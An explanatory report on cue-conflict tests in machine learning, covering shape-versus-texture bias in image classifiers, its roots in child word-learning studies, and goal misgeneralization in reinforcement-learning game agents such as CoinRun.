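# Cue-conflict tests for identifying which input cue drives a neural network's behavior

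## What is a cue-conflict test, and why is ordinary test accuracy not enough?

A cue-conflict test is an experiment to find which cues a trained neural network uses. A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a collection of examples. A cue is any property of the input that carries information about the correct answer, such as an object's shape, surface texture, color or position. In ordinary data, several cues usually point to the same answer, so the experimenter builds inputs on which they point to different answers and records which cue the network follows.

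Two cases illustrate the method. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed a standard image classifier a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and its top answer was "Indian elephant". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Ordinary testing had not revealed either problem, because the classifier recognized ordinary photographs of cats and the agent completed ordinary levels.

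### Two rules with the same score

In the coin game, "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" call for the same moves on every training level. They also earn the same reward on every new level with the coin in its usual place, so testing on any number of these levels would not show which rule the agent had learned. If the coin is halfway along the level, the two rules call for different moves. Photographs present a looser version of the same problem, since a cat's outline and a cat's fur normally appear together. An input is called matched if its cues point to the same answer, as in training, and a conflict input if they point to different answers.

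Machine learning developers usually check a network by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set aside part of the data, train the network on the rest, and then score it on the part it has not seen. This reveals when a network has merely memorized its training examples, but not when it has learned the wrong one of two cues that agree, because the cues also agree in the held-out examples.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both perform well on the training data but behave differently on some other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*,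 call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. In computer vision, medical imaging and several other applications, they found that arbitrary choices such as the random seed left held-out performance unchanged but altered performance on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular property of a predictor. A cue-conflict test is one such stress test.

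A network can also learn an unwanted cue because the training data favor it, rather than because it predicts the label exactly as well as the intended cue, as in the coin levels. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which appeared around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the image of the lesion may have lacked, so the most accurate predictor for that dataset had to use it. Marking ink around a harmless mole would reveal this reliance, just as moving the coin does in the coin levels.

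The two kinds of score can differ greatly. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to name one of four shapes, each drawn in one of four textures. In one condition, texture strongly predicted the label during training. One network trained this way classified every matched test image correctly, but on conflict images it named the right shape 3.8% of the time and the class indicated by the texture 93.7% of the time.

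### A model with two cues

A small model makes the argument exact. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two classes, cat (+1) and elephant (−1). Let s be the class that the shape indicates and t the class that the texture indicates, each either +1 or −1. The classifier computes

evidence = w_s·s + w_t·t + noise

and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. The weights w_s and w_t set the influence of shape and texture, and the noise term stands for everything else in the image that pushes the answer one way or the other.

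On a matched input, both s and t equal the correct class y, so the evidence is (w_s + w_t)·y + noise. If the noise is small, the network's answer is correct whenever w_s + w_t is positive. For example, a network with weights of 0.9 on shape and 0.1 on texture classifies every matched input correctly, and so does one with the weights swapped. Matched training data constrain only the sum of the weights, no matter how much data there is.

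An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture has s = +1 and t = −1. The evidence is then w_s − w_t + noise, and the answer is "elephant" if w_t is the larger weight. With an elephant's shape and a cat's texture, the evidence is w_t − w_s + noise, and the answer is "cat" if w_t is larger, so it again matches the texture. The sign of w_t − w_s, which training did not determine, decides the answer on conflict inputs.

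This tie holds only while both cues always agree with the label. A cue's precision is the probability that it agrees with the correct label in the training data. If texture's precision falls below 1 while shape's stays at 1, some training images are conflict inputs, and a network with w_t above w_s misclassifies them.

Even when many weights fit the data, training is more likely to reach some than others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied a related but more complex model in which each of two features has a predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and an availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less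 predictive.

### Four test conditions

Conflict inputs are one of four cue combinations an experimenter can present. Park and colleagues used a separate test set for each: shape and texture matched, shape and texture in conflict, shape with the texture weakened or removed, and texture with the object mostly removed. In the two-cue model, removing a cue means setting s or t to zero. The table shows the model's predictions for four networks when the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2.

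| Weights (w_s, w_t) | Matched: correct | Conflict: texture answers | Shape only: correct | Texture only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 69% |
| 0.3, 0.5 | over 99.99% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| 2.0, 2.2 | over 99.99% | 84% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 69% | over 99.99% |

Testing on matched inputs shows whether a network has learned the task. Without this check, odd answers on conflict inputs might only mean that it hasn't. Matched inputs don't distinguish the four networks here, though, because all of them score at the ceiling.

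The conflict column shows that the network in the top row follows shape and the one in the bottom row follows texture. But the network with weights 0.3 and 0.5 and the one with weights 2.0 and 2.2 both give the texture answer 84% of the time, because the difference between the weights is the same in both. They differ only in the single-cue columns. Without texture, the network with the small weights drops to 93% correct, while the accuracy of the network with the large weights doesn't measurably change, because either cue is enough by itself.

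Real classifiers run into a similar difficulty, which is worse because they have many classes and often give an answer that matches neither cue. The common score, shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first recognizes almost nothing. They therefore measure sensitivity to each cue separately.

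The weakness of single-cue inputs is that they look unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tried black silhouettes and edge drawings before they turned to conflict images. Convolutional networks (image classifiers that build up from small local filters) did much worse on these than people did. The networks may have made little use of shape, or they may equally have had trouble with pictures so unlike photographs. The conflict images were meant to avoid this confound because their statistics are closer to those of natural images. Single-cue inputs also rarely remove the other cues completely. In one benchmark by Park and colleagues, the "texture" images blended 90% texture with 10% degraded object.

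### Preference, reliance and decodability

Three different quantities come up in this literature, and a measurement of one does not settle the others.

- Cue preference is which cue the network follows on conflict inputs.
- Cue reliance is how much the network's performance on ordinary inputs depends on a cue. The usual way to measure it is cue suppression: the experimenter weakens or removes one cue, without inserting a rival, and records the loss of accuracy.
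- Decodability is how well a simple classifier can read a cue from the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish preference from reliance in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. The two middle rows of the table show why this distinction is needed, because they have the same preference but different reliance. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is more salient, even if the network relies more on another cue for ordinary recognition. The two-cue model can produce such a reversal if the conflict images present one cue more strongly than ordinary images do. For example, a network might have weights of 0.5 on shape and 0.3 on texture,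 and the test images might carry texture at double strength, so that t is +2 or −2. Texture then contributes 0.6 against 0.5 for shape and wins most conflicts, although removing shape would reduce accuracy more on ordinary images.

Papers differ in what they mean by "reliance". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use it for how much more closely a network's answers track one feature than the other over a grid of test points, many of which put the two features in conflict. That is closer to what this report calls preference.

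The two-cue model has no term for decodability, which is how well a cue can be recovered from a network's activations. The model's weights describe only how the cues determine the answer, so a network with w_t equal to zero could still encode t in its activations. To measure decodability, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze a trained network and fitted a single linear layer to predict the shape, texture or color of each image from the activations of one layer. When shape and color both predicted the training label perfectly, color was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape considerably less so.

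A cue can also be easy to decode from a network's activations and yet rarely determine its answer. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which produce text answers to questions about images, on photographs of one object with the name of another written across them. Among answers that matched either cue, the model Gemma-4-12B named the pictured object 93.4% of the time and the written word only 6.6%. Yet at the best layer of every model they probed, a linear classifier recovered both object and word from the activations with an average accuracy of at least 96%.

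### From word learning to neural networks

Gavrikov and colleagues describe the cue conflict as a classic tool of experimental psychology. The shape-texture version goes back to a 1988 study of word learning by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure. A three-year-old saw a U-shaped wooden toy about two inches square and heard, "This is a dax." The child then saw seven more toys, some with the same shape but a different size or material, and others with the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher asked whether each toy was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was. Children from about the age of two extend such a word to solid objects of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias.

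A child learning the word "dax" faces a similar problem to a network trained on matched inputs. After hearing one toy called a dax, the child can't tell whether the word refers to the toy's shape or its material. To find out, the child needs to learn whether the word also applies to a toy that has one property without the other. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't tell whether the word means rabbits, animals or white things.

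Ritter and colleagues adapted the child's test to networks, using color as the cue that competes with shape. They arranged photographs of objects from the psychologists' experiments in threes: a probe, an object with the same shape in another color, and an object with the same color in another shape. They gave the probe the label of whichever object was closer to it in the network's internal features. An Inception network, a leading image classifier of the time, chose the shape match in 68% of cases, a shape bias of 0.68. They then trained fifteen copies that differed only in their random starting weights. All fifteen reached nearly the same accuracy, but their shape bias averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.05, or two to three of the fifty image triples. The correlation between accuracy and shape bias was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero with so few networks.

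In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture instead, without using a novel word. They filled the silhouettes of 40 familiar objects with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and compared the probabilities that a trained classifier gave to the two objects. The object matching the texture had the higher probability on 23 images, and the object matching the shape on 17. On most images both probabilities were low and close together, since the classifier's top answer matched either object on only nine of the 40. The near-even total also hid a difference between types of object, with shape having the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals.

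## Which cue do image classifiers follow when shape and texture disagree?

Convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly follow texture, whereas people follow shape almost every time. The main evidence is Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, which produced the cat with elephant skin. Kim and colleagues say it is still the most widely used test of this kind, so many newer networks have scores on the same images.

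In the test by Baker and colleagues, the classifier's top answer usually matched neither the shape nor the texture, perhaps because it couldn't recognize either one even when shown alone. Geirhos and colleagues guarded against this by making their test images only from pictures that their networks already classified correctly.

### Making the conflict images

The experiment used 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, cat and truck. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side.

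The researchers ran every photograph through four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). All four were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced any photograph that at least one network misclassified.

The researchers combined the pictures using style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. The photographs allowed 7,680 pairings, but the researchers made only five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category. One person could classify the resulting 1,280 images in 47 minutes. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture categories matched, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, which left 1,200 conflict images.

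Networks trained on ImageNet assign each image one of 1,000 narrow labels, so the researchers mapped these to the test's 16 broad labels. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into nested categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

Ten people classified the same images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the networks pass information in only one direction. The researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture.

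### People chose shape and the networks chose texture

As a formula, the score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of shape and texture answers. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet reached 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Both people and networks gave many images a label that matched neither the shape nor the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) trained a ResNet-50 that labeled 11.7% of the images by shape, 48.4% by texture and the remaining 39.9% as something else. Shape bias leaves out that last group, so the network's score was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. Its "texture bias" was therefore about 80%, even though it labeled fewer than half of the images by texture. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the texture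 result to flaws in the images and in the shape-bias score.

Geirhos and colleagues checked the contrast between people and networks in several ways. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also followed texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. When a second group of people was told to ignore texture, their answers hardly differed from the first group's. A third group, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still gave a large share of shape answers. With filled silhouettes like those of Baker and colleagues, people again favored shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

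Young children resemble adults on this test, with an average of 88% shape answers at ages four to six, but monkeys may not. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to discriminate between ten kinds of object and then showed them images from the Geirhos set. Without a conflict, the animals' accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across shapes. On elephant shapes with chair texture, it fell to 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two choices. Other pairings had milder effects. The evidence is weak because it comes from a conference abstract about two animals, but it suggests that a visual system can recognize objects well without the consistent shape preference that people have.

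### Retraining on images with useless texture

The texture preference could come from the design of convolutional networks or from the photographs they learn from. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues made a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The object's outline mostly survived, but its surface texture now came from an unrelated painting, so texture predicted the label at roughly chance level. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one used for the test images so that the result would not depend on a single method.

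A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on standard ImageNet. The architecture therefore doesn't force the network to follow texture.

This explanation holds only if small patches of texture are enough to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs but not the stylized ones. The researchers tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts to one another. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked answers. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the scores were 86.4% and 48.9%. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%.

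The BagNet results describe the two datasets and don't show how an unrestricted ResNet-50 works. They do explain why such a network might learn little about overall shape from ImageNet. If small patches are enough to classify most of the photographs, training does little to make the network learn anything else.

The network trained on ordinary photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on stylized images, while the one trained on stylized images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The second network was also more accurate than the first under every distortion the researchers tried except blur. But it was less accurate on undistorted ordinary photographs, where its top answer was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the first network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought this accuracy to 76.7%.

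### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Training on randomly repainted photographs is an extreme intervention. Hermann and colleagues looked for milder influences in the usual way of training a network, and first tested whether shape is harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, a design from 1970s psychology. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter, so shape was not too difficult for these networks.

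Developers usually augment their training images, altering them at random so that the network copes with more variety. A standard augmentation is to crop each photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A crop that small might show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped to the center of each image instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet. ImageNet accuracy fell by about six points for both networks.

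They then applied color distortion, blur and noise to the training images. Each raised shape bias a little, and the effects added up. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. All figures are percentages, and the "neither" column is what is left after subtracting shape and texture answers.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | ImageNet accuracy |
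|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 76.6 |
| + color distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 73.5 |
| + changes applied to more images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 71.1 |

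The network gave more than three times as many shape answers, and the share of images for which it gave neither the shape nor the texture answer hardly changed. A higher shape bias alone would not show that the network named more shapes, because the bias also rises when texture answers fall. But accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by 5.5 points.

The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with several self-supervised objectives, in which the network learns from unlabeled images by solving a made-up task. In this comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on labels had a shape bias of 21.9%, one trained to detect how far an image had been rotated had 32.3%, and one trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, had 37.0%. SimCLR makes those copies using crops, color distortion and blur. Training on labels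 with the same alterations gave a shape bias of 40.4%, so the alterations were probably responsible for most of SimCLR's effect.

The rotation task raised AlexNet's shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0%, the largest gain from any of the objectives. The separate counts show that most of this gain came from the network naming fewer textures. Texture answers fell from 41.2% to 24.3% of images, while shape answers rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%.

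Changing the architecture also had modest effects. Replacing convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which lets the network weigh parts of an image by their content, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to imitate the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%. None of the objectives or architectures produced a majority of shape answers, although shape could still be decoded from the networks' internal activations.

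Whether shape bias goes with better recognition depends on what the experimenter varies. Across 16 well-performing ImageNet networks, shape bias rose with accuracy (correlation 0.66), but in the augmentation experiments the most shape-biased network was the least accurate.

### Newer classifiers

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way still tend to follow texture. Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.77 for a ResNet-50 on the Geirhos images, which is a shape bias of 23%. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found that a standard ResNet-34 also follows texture. They then trained a second ResNet-34 partly to copy the outputs of a network that used event-camera recordings. An event camera records only changes in brightness, which makes edges stand out. The second network's answers moved well toward shape, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from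 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues describe the shift toward shape as a change of preference and do not claim that the network relies less on texture in ordinary recognition. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks also mostly followed texture on conflict images made from a smaller dataset, and training with language guidance shifted them toward shape.

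Classifiers trained on much larger collections give more shape answers. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a score of 87% for ViT-22B, then the highest on record for a vision model. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention. Hermann and colleagues had found that attention alone makes little difference, so the score is probably due more to the size of the network and its training set of four billion images than to the change of architecture.

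Size doesn't guarantee a strong shape preference, though. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP networks, which are trained to match images with captions, and only one chose shape significantly more often than texture. All three of the self-supervised DINOv2 networks they tested did. Most vision-language models have a stronger shape preference than a common CLIP image encoder, which scores roughly 60%, but a much weaker one than people, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

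The highest shape-bias scores came from models that generate images. Imagen, a text-to-image model, reaches 99% when researchers use it as a classifier. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that generative models lean much more toward shape than traditional convolutional networks, with large differences between object categories. One explanation was that learning to generate images teaches a model more about shape than learning to label them.

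Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. When used as a classifier, Imagen first shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They tested an OpenCLIP network, without retraining it, on images that had been shrunk the same way and then enlarged, and separately on blurred images. The last column of the table gives accuracy over 17 sets of altered images, such as noisy photographs and sketches.

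| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| The same, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| The same, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring had a similar effect on an ordinary ResNet-101, which reached 0.80. None of the networks' weights changed, so these gains came from weakening one of the two cues. Imagen's 99% is therefore poor evidence that generative training produces a preference for shape.

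The blur result is also relevant to the human score. Wolff and colleagues point out that the eye and early visual system filter out fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, and the blur that worked best for the network was close to this natural filter. People in the Geirhos experiment may therefore have had less texture information than the networks did, which could also partly explain why they found it so hard to report texture when asked.

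A gap between people and networks remains on newly made test images. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested both on conflict images built from 3D models of objects. When only the outer contour indicated shape, five leading networks named the shape on an average of 35% of trials and the texture on 27%, a shape bias of about 56%. People named the shape correctly on 87% of trials, but they were told to look for it, so their figure isn't a shape bias and isn't directly comparable with the networks' 56%.

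### Training that imitates infant vision

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) raised shape bias without a larger network or more images. Newborns have blurry vision, low contrast sensitivity and little color vision, all of which improve over years. The researchers collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images. A network received images as a newborn might see them early in training and in full quality later. All test images were in full quality.

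Each training image went through three filters set to a simulated age. The first blurred it, and another blended it with a gray version of itself. The contrast filter split the image into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and deleted every component whose power was below a threshold:

T(t) = β · P_max · (1 − C(t)) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here t is the age in months, P_max is the power of the image's strongest component, and C(t) is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how fast the threshold falls. With β at 0.0001 and C near zero, the filter deletes any component with less than a ten-thousandth of P_max. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the filter keeps the whole image.

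The main comparison used ResNet-50 and 1.5 million photographs from the ecoset dataset. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The researchers picked three settings of the developmental schedule. The one that favored accuracy improved both figures, to 0.70 and 65.0%. A balanced setting reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy. The third, which simulated the slowest development at one month per pass through the data, reached a shape bias of 0.90. The balanced schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

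Lu and colleagues call this the strongest reliance on shape yet reported, but Imagen's 0.99 is higher. Small differences between their scores and other papers' scores mean little, because Lu and colleagues take the median of the 16 categories' shape biases. Their comparison with their own baseline is more informative, since both networks used the same architecture, training photographs and other augmentations.

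Earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on blur, but in this study contrast mattered more. Networks trained with only the contrast filter had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for only the blur filter and 0.85 for all three filters together. Each condition had one training run, but the gap between contrast and blur is large. The researchers also shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network received the same range of degraded images in random order, and repeated this comparison with three random seeds. Shape bias was lower with shuffling through most of training. The result suggests that seeing degraded images early has an effect beyond that of ordinary augmentation.

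In the same study, Lu and colleagues found that a network can score high on the Geirhos images and still fail to recognize most shapes in another test. This test used pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a forest or a market, are arranged to form the shape of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images did little better, at 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The network with the slowest developmental schedule reached 36.2%.

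## What does a trained game agent do when its goal is moved?

When two cues conflict, game agents also follow one over the other, but they respond with a series of actions instead of a label. In the best-known tests, agents kept heading to where the goal had always been in training, even though it had been moved.

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, here the pixels of the game screen, and takes an action such as jumping or moving right. A neural network serves as the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. Certain events in the game give the agent a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward, without any explicit statement of the goal.

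An agent that plays only one level can memorize a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues therefore used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level with a new arrangement of obstacles. They trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. To do well on so many levels, an agent has to learn general skills such as avoiding enemies.

### The coin and the cheese

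CoinRun, the game with the moved coin, is one of the Procgen games. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In training, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end, but in the test levels the researchers put it in a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally still went to the right-hand end, where there was no longer any reward.

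The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this result as its example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal it was rewarded for.

The second test used a maze in which a mouse searches for a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese in a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the corner.

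Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found the same failure in a simpler maze of their own, where the cheese was in the top left corner during training. They also built a version where the cheese lay on a dish during training, and the dish could be anywhere in the maze. When they separated the cheese from the dish, agents that had never seen them apart did badly at reaching the cheese. The competing cue can therefore be an object as well as a place.

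The cue an agent follows can be another player. DeepMind (2022) described an agent that had to visit a set of spheres in the correct order and could do so in training by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

### Keys and Chests

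In another game from the study by Langosco and colleagues, the researchers changed the ratio of keys to chests instead of moving anything. The agent walks through a maze that contains both. It picks up any key it comes to, and if it reaches a chest while holding a key, it uses up the key and opens the chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

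The number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. Training levels had fewer keys than chests, so each additional key let the agent open another chest. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was holding.

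In CoinRun, an agent could earn the full reward in every training level by going to the end. Collecting keys never matched the reward this well in the keys-and-chests task, because an agent that collected every key but opened no chests would have earned nothing. The agent had to learn something about chests, and it did open them in the test levels. Its behavior shows only that it gave keys too much weight once they were plentiful, whereas the coin test shows an agent choosing one goal over another.

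### Wrong goal or poor play

When a classifier calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant, its answer is evidence that it relied on texture. An agent that fails to collect a coin may have gone somewhere else, but it may also have run into an enemy or got stuck. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues compare a CoinRun agent tested with the coin moved to one that can no longer play because they corrupted its view of the game by changing the contrast. The reward is low in both cases, so tests of agents need a separate check of competence.

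For CoinRun, the researchers counted two kinds of failure. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and they measured these failures on levels like those used in training. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed a moved coin but still reached the end. Reaching the end takes the same jumping and dodging as before, so these cases are hard to attribute to incompetence.

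Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check with two scores. The first was each agent's true reward on ordinary levels. The second was what it would have earned on conflict levels if the reward had been for the other cue, such as reaching the corner. Their agents scored high on both, whereas an agent that was merely lost would have scored low on the second.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the path comes from an "agent" in a strict sense, a policy that is trying to reach some goal. The other is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it without aiming at anything. For a path τ, the two probabilities are

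p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over all candidate goals R, and the second over all candidate devices d. Each weight η is the plausibility assigned to a candidate before seeing the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths have, on average, a higher p_agt than p_dev.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where any accessible square could be the goal. A device could react only to the type of square it was facing, such as a wall or an empty square. They then constructed four kinds of path. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

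| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, random moves until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates the path in the third row, a failure of capability, from the other three. It can't distinguish a path to the old place from a path to the new one, but the reward already does that. The evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, and none came from a trained network. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, the evidence that the agents were competent is their visible behavior.

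*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also does not formally specify what counts as low reward. This matters in CoinRun, where an agent can ignore the coin and still collect it on many levels.

### How often an agent hits a coin it ignores

A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level often lies on or near the route to the right-hand end. An agent that takes this route will sometimes run into the coin, and the game counts this as success. The share of coins collected is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many an agent that ignores the coin would collect.

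Langosco and colleagues measured how often a policy would touch the coin's location if it treated the coin as invisible, and used the result as the baseline for an agent that misgeneralizes completely. The standard agent misgeneralized somewhat less often than this baseline, perhaps because the visible coin attracted it slightly. But an agent that dies before the end of the level doesn't count as misgeneralizing either, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it collected more coins.

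The baseline has to come from a policy that moves much like the agent under test. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes some maze agents that needed only 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for random movement. With random movement as the baseline, these agents would have seemed to be pursuing objects they could not see.

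In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin always on the right, again on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, a simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin 55.50% of the time.

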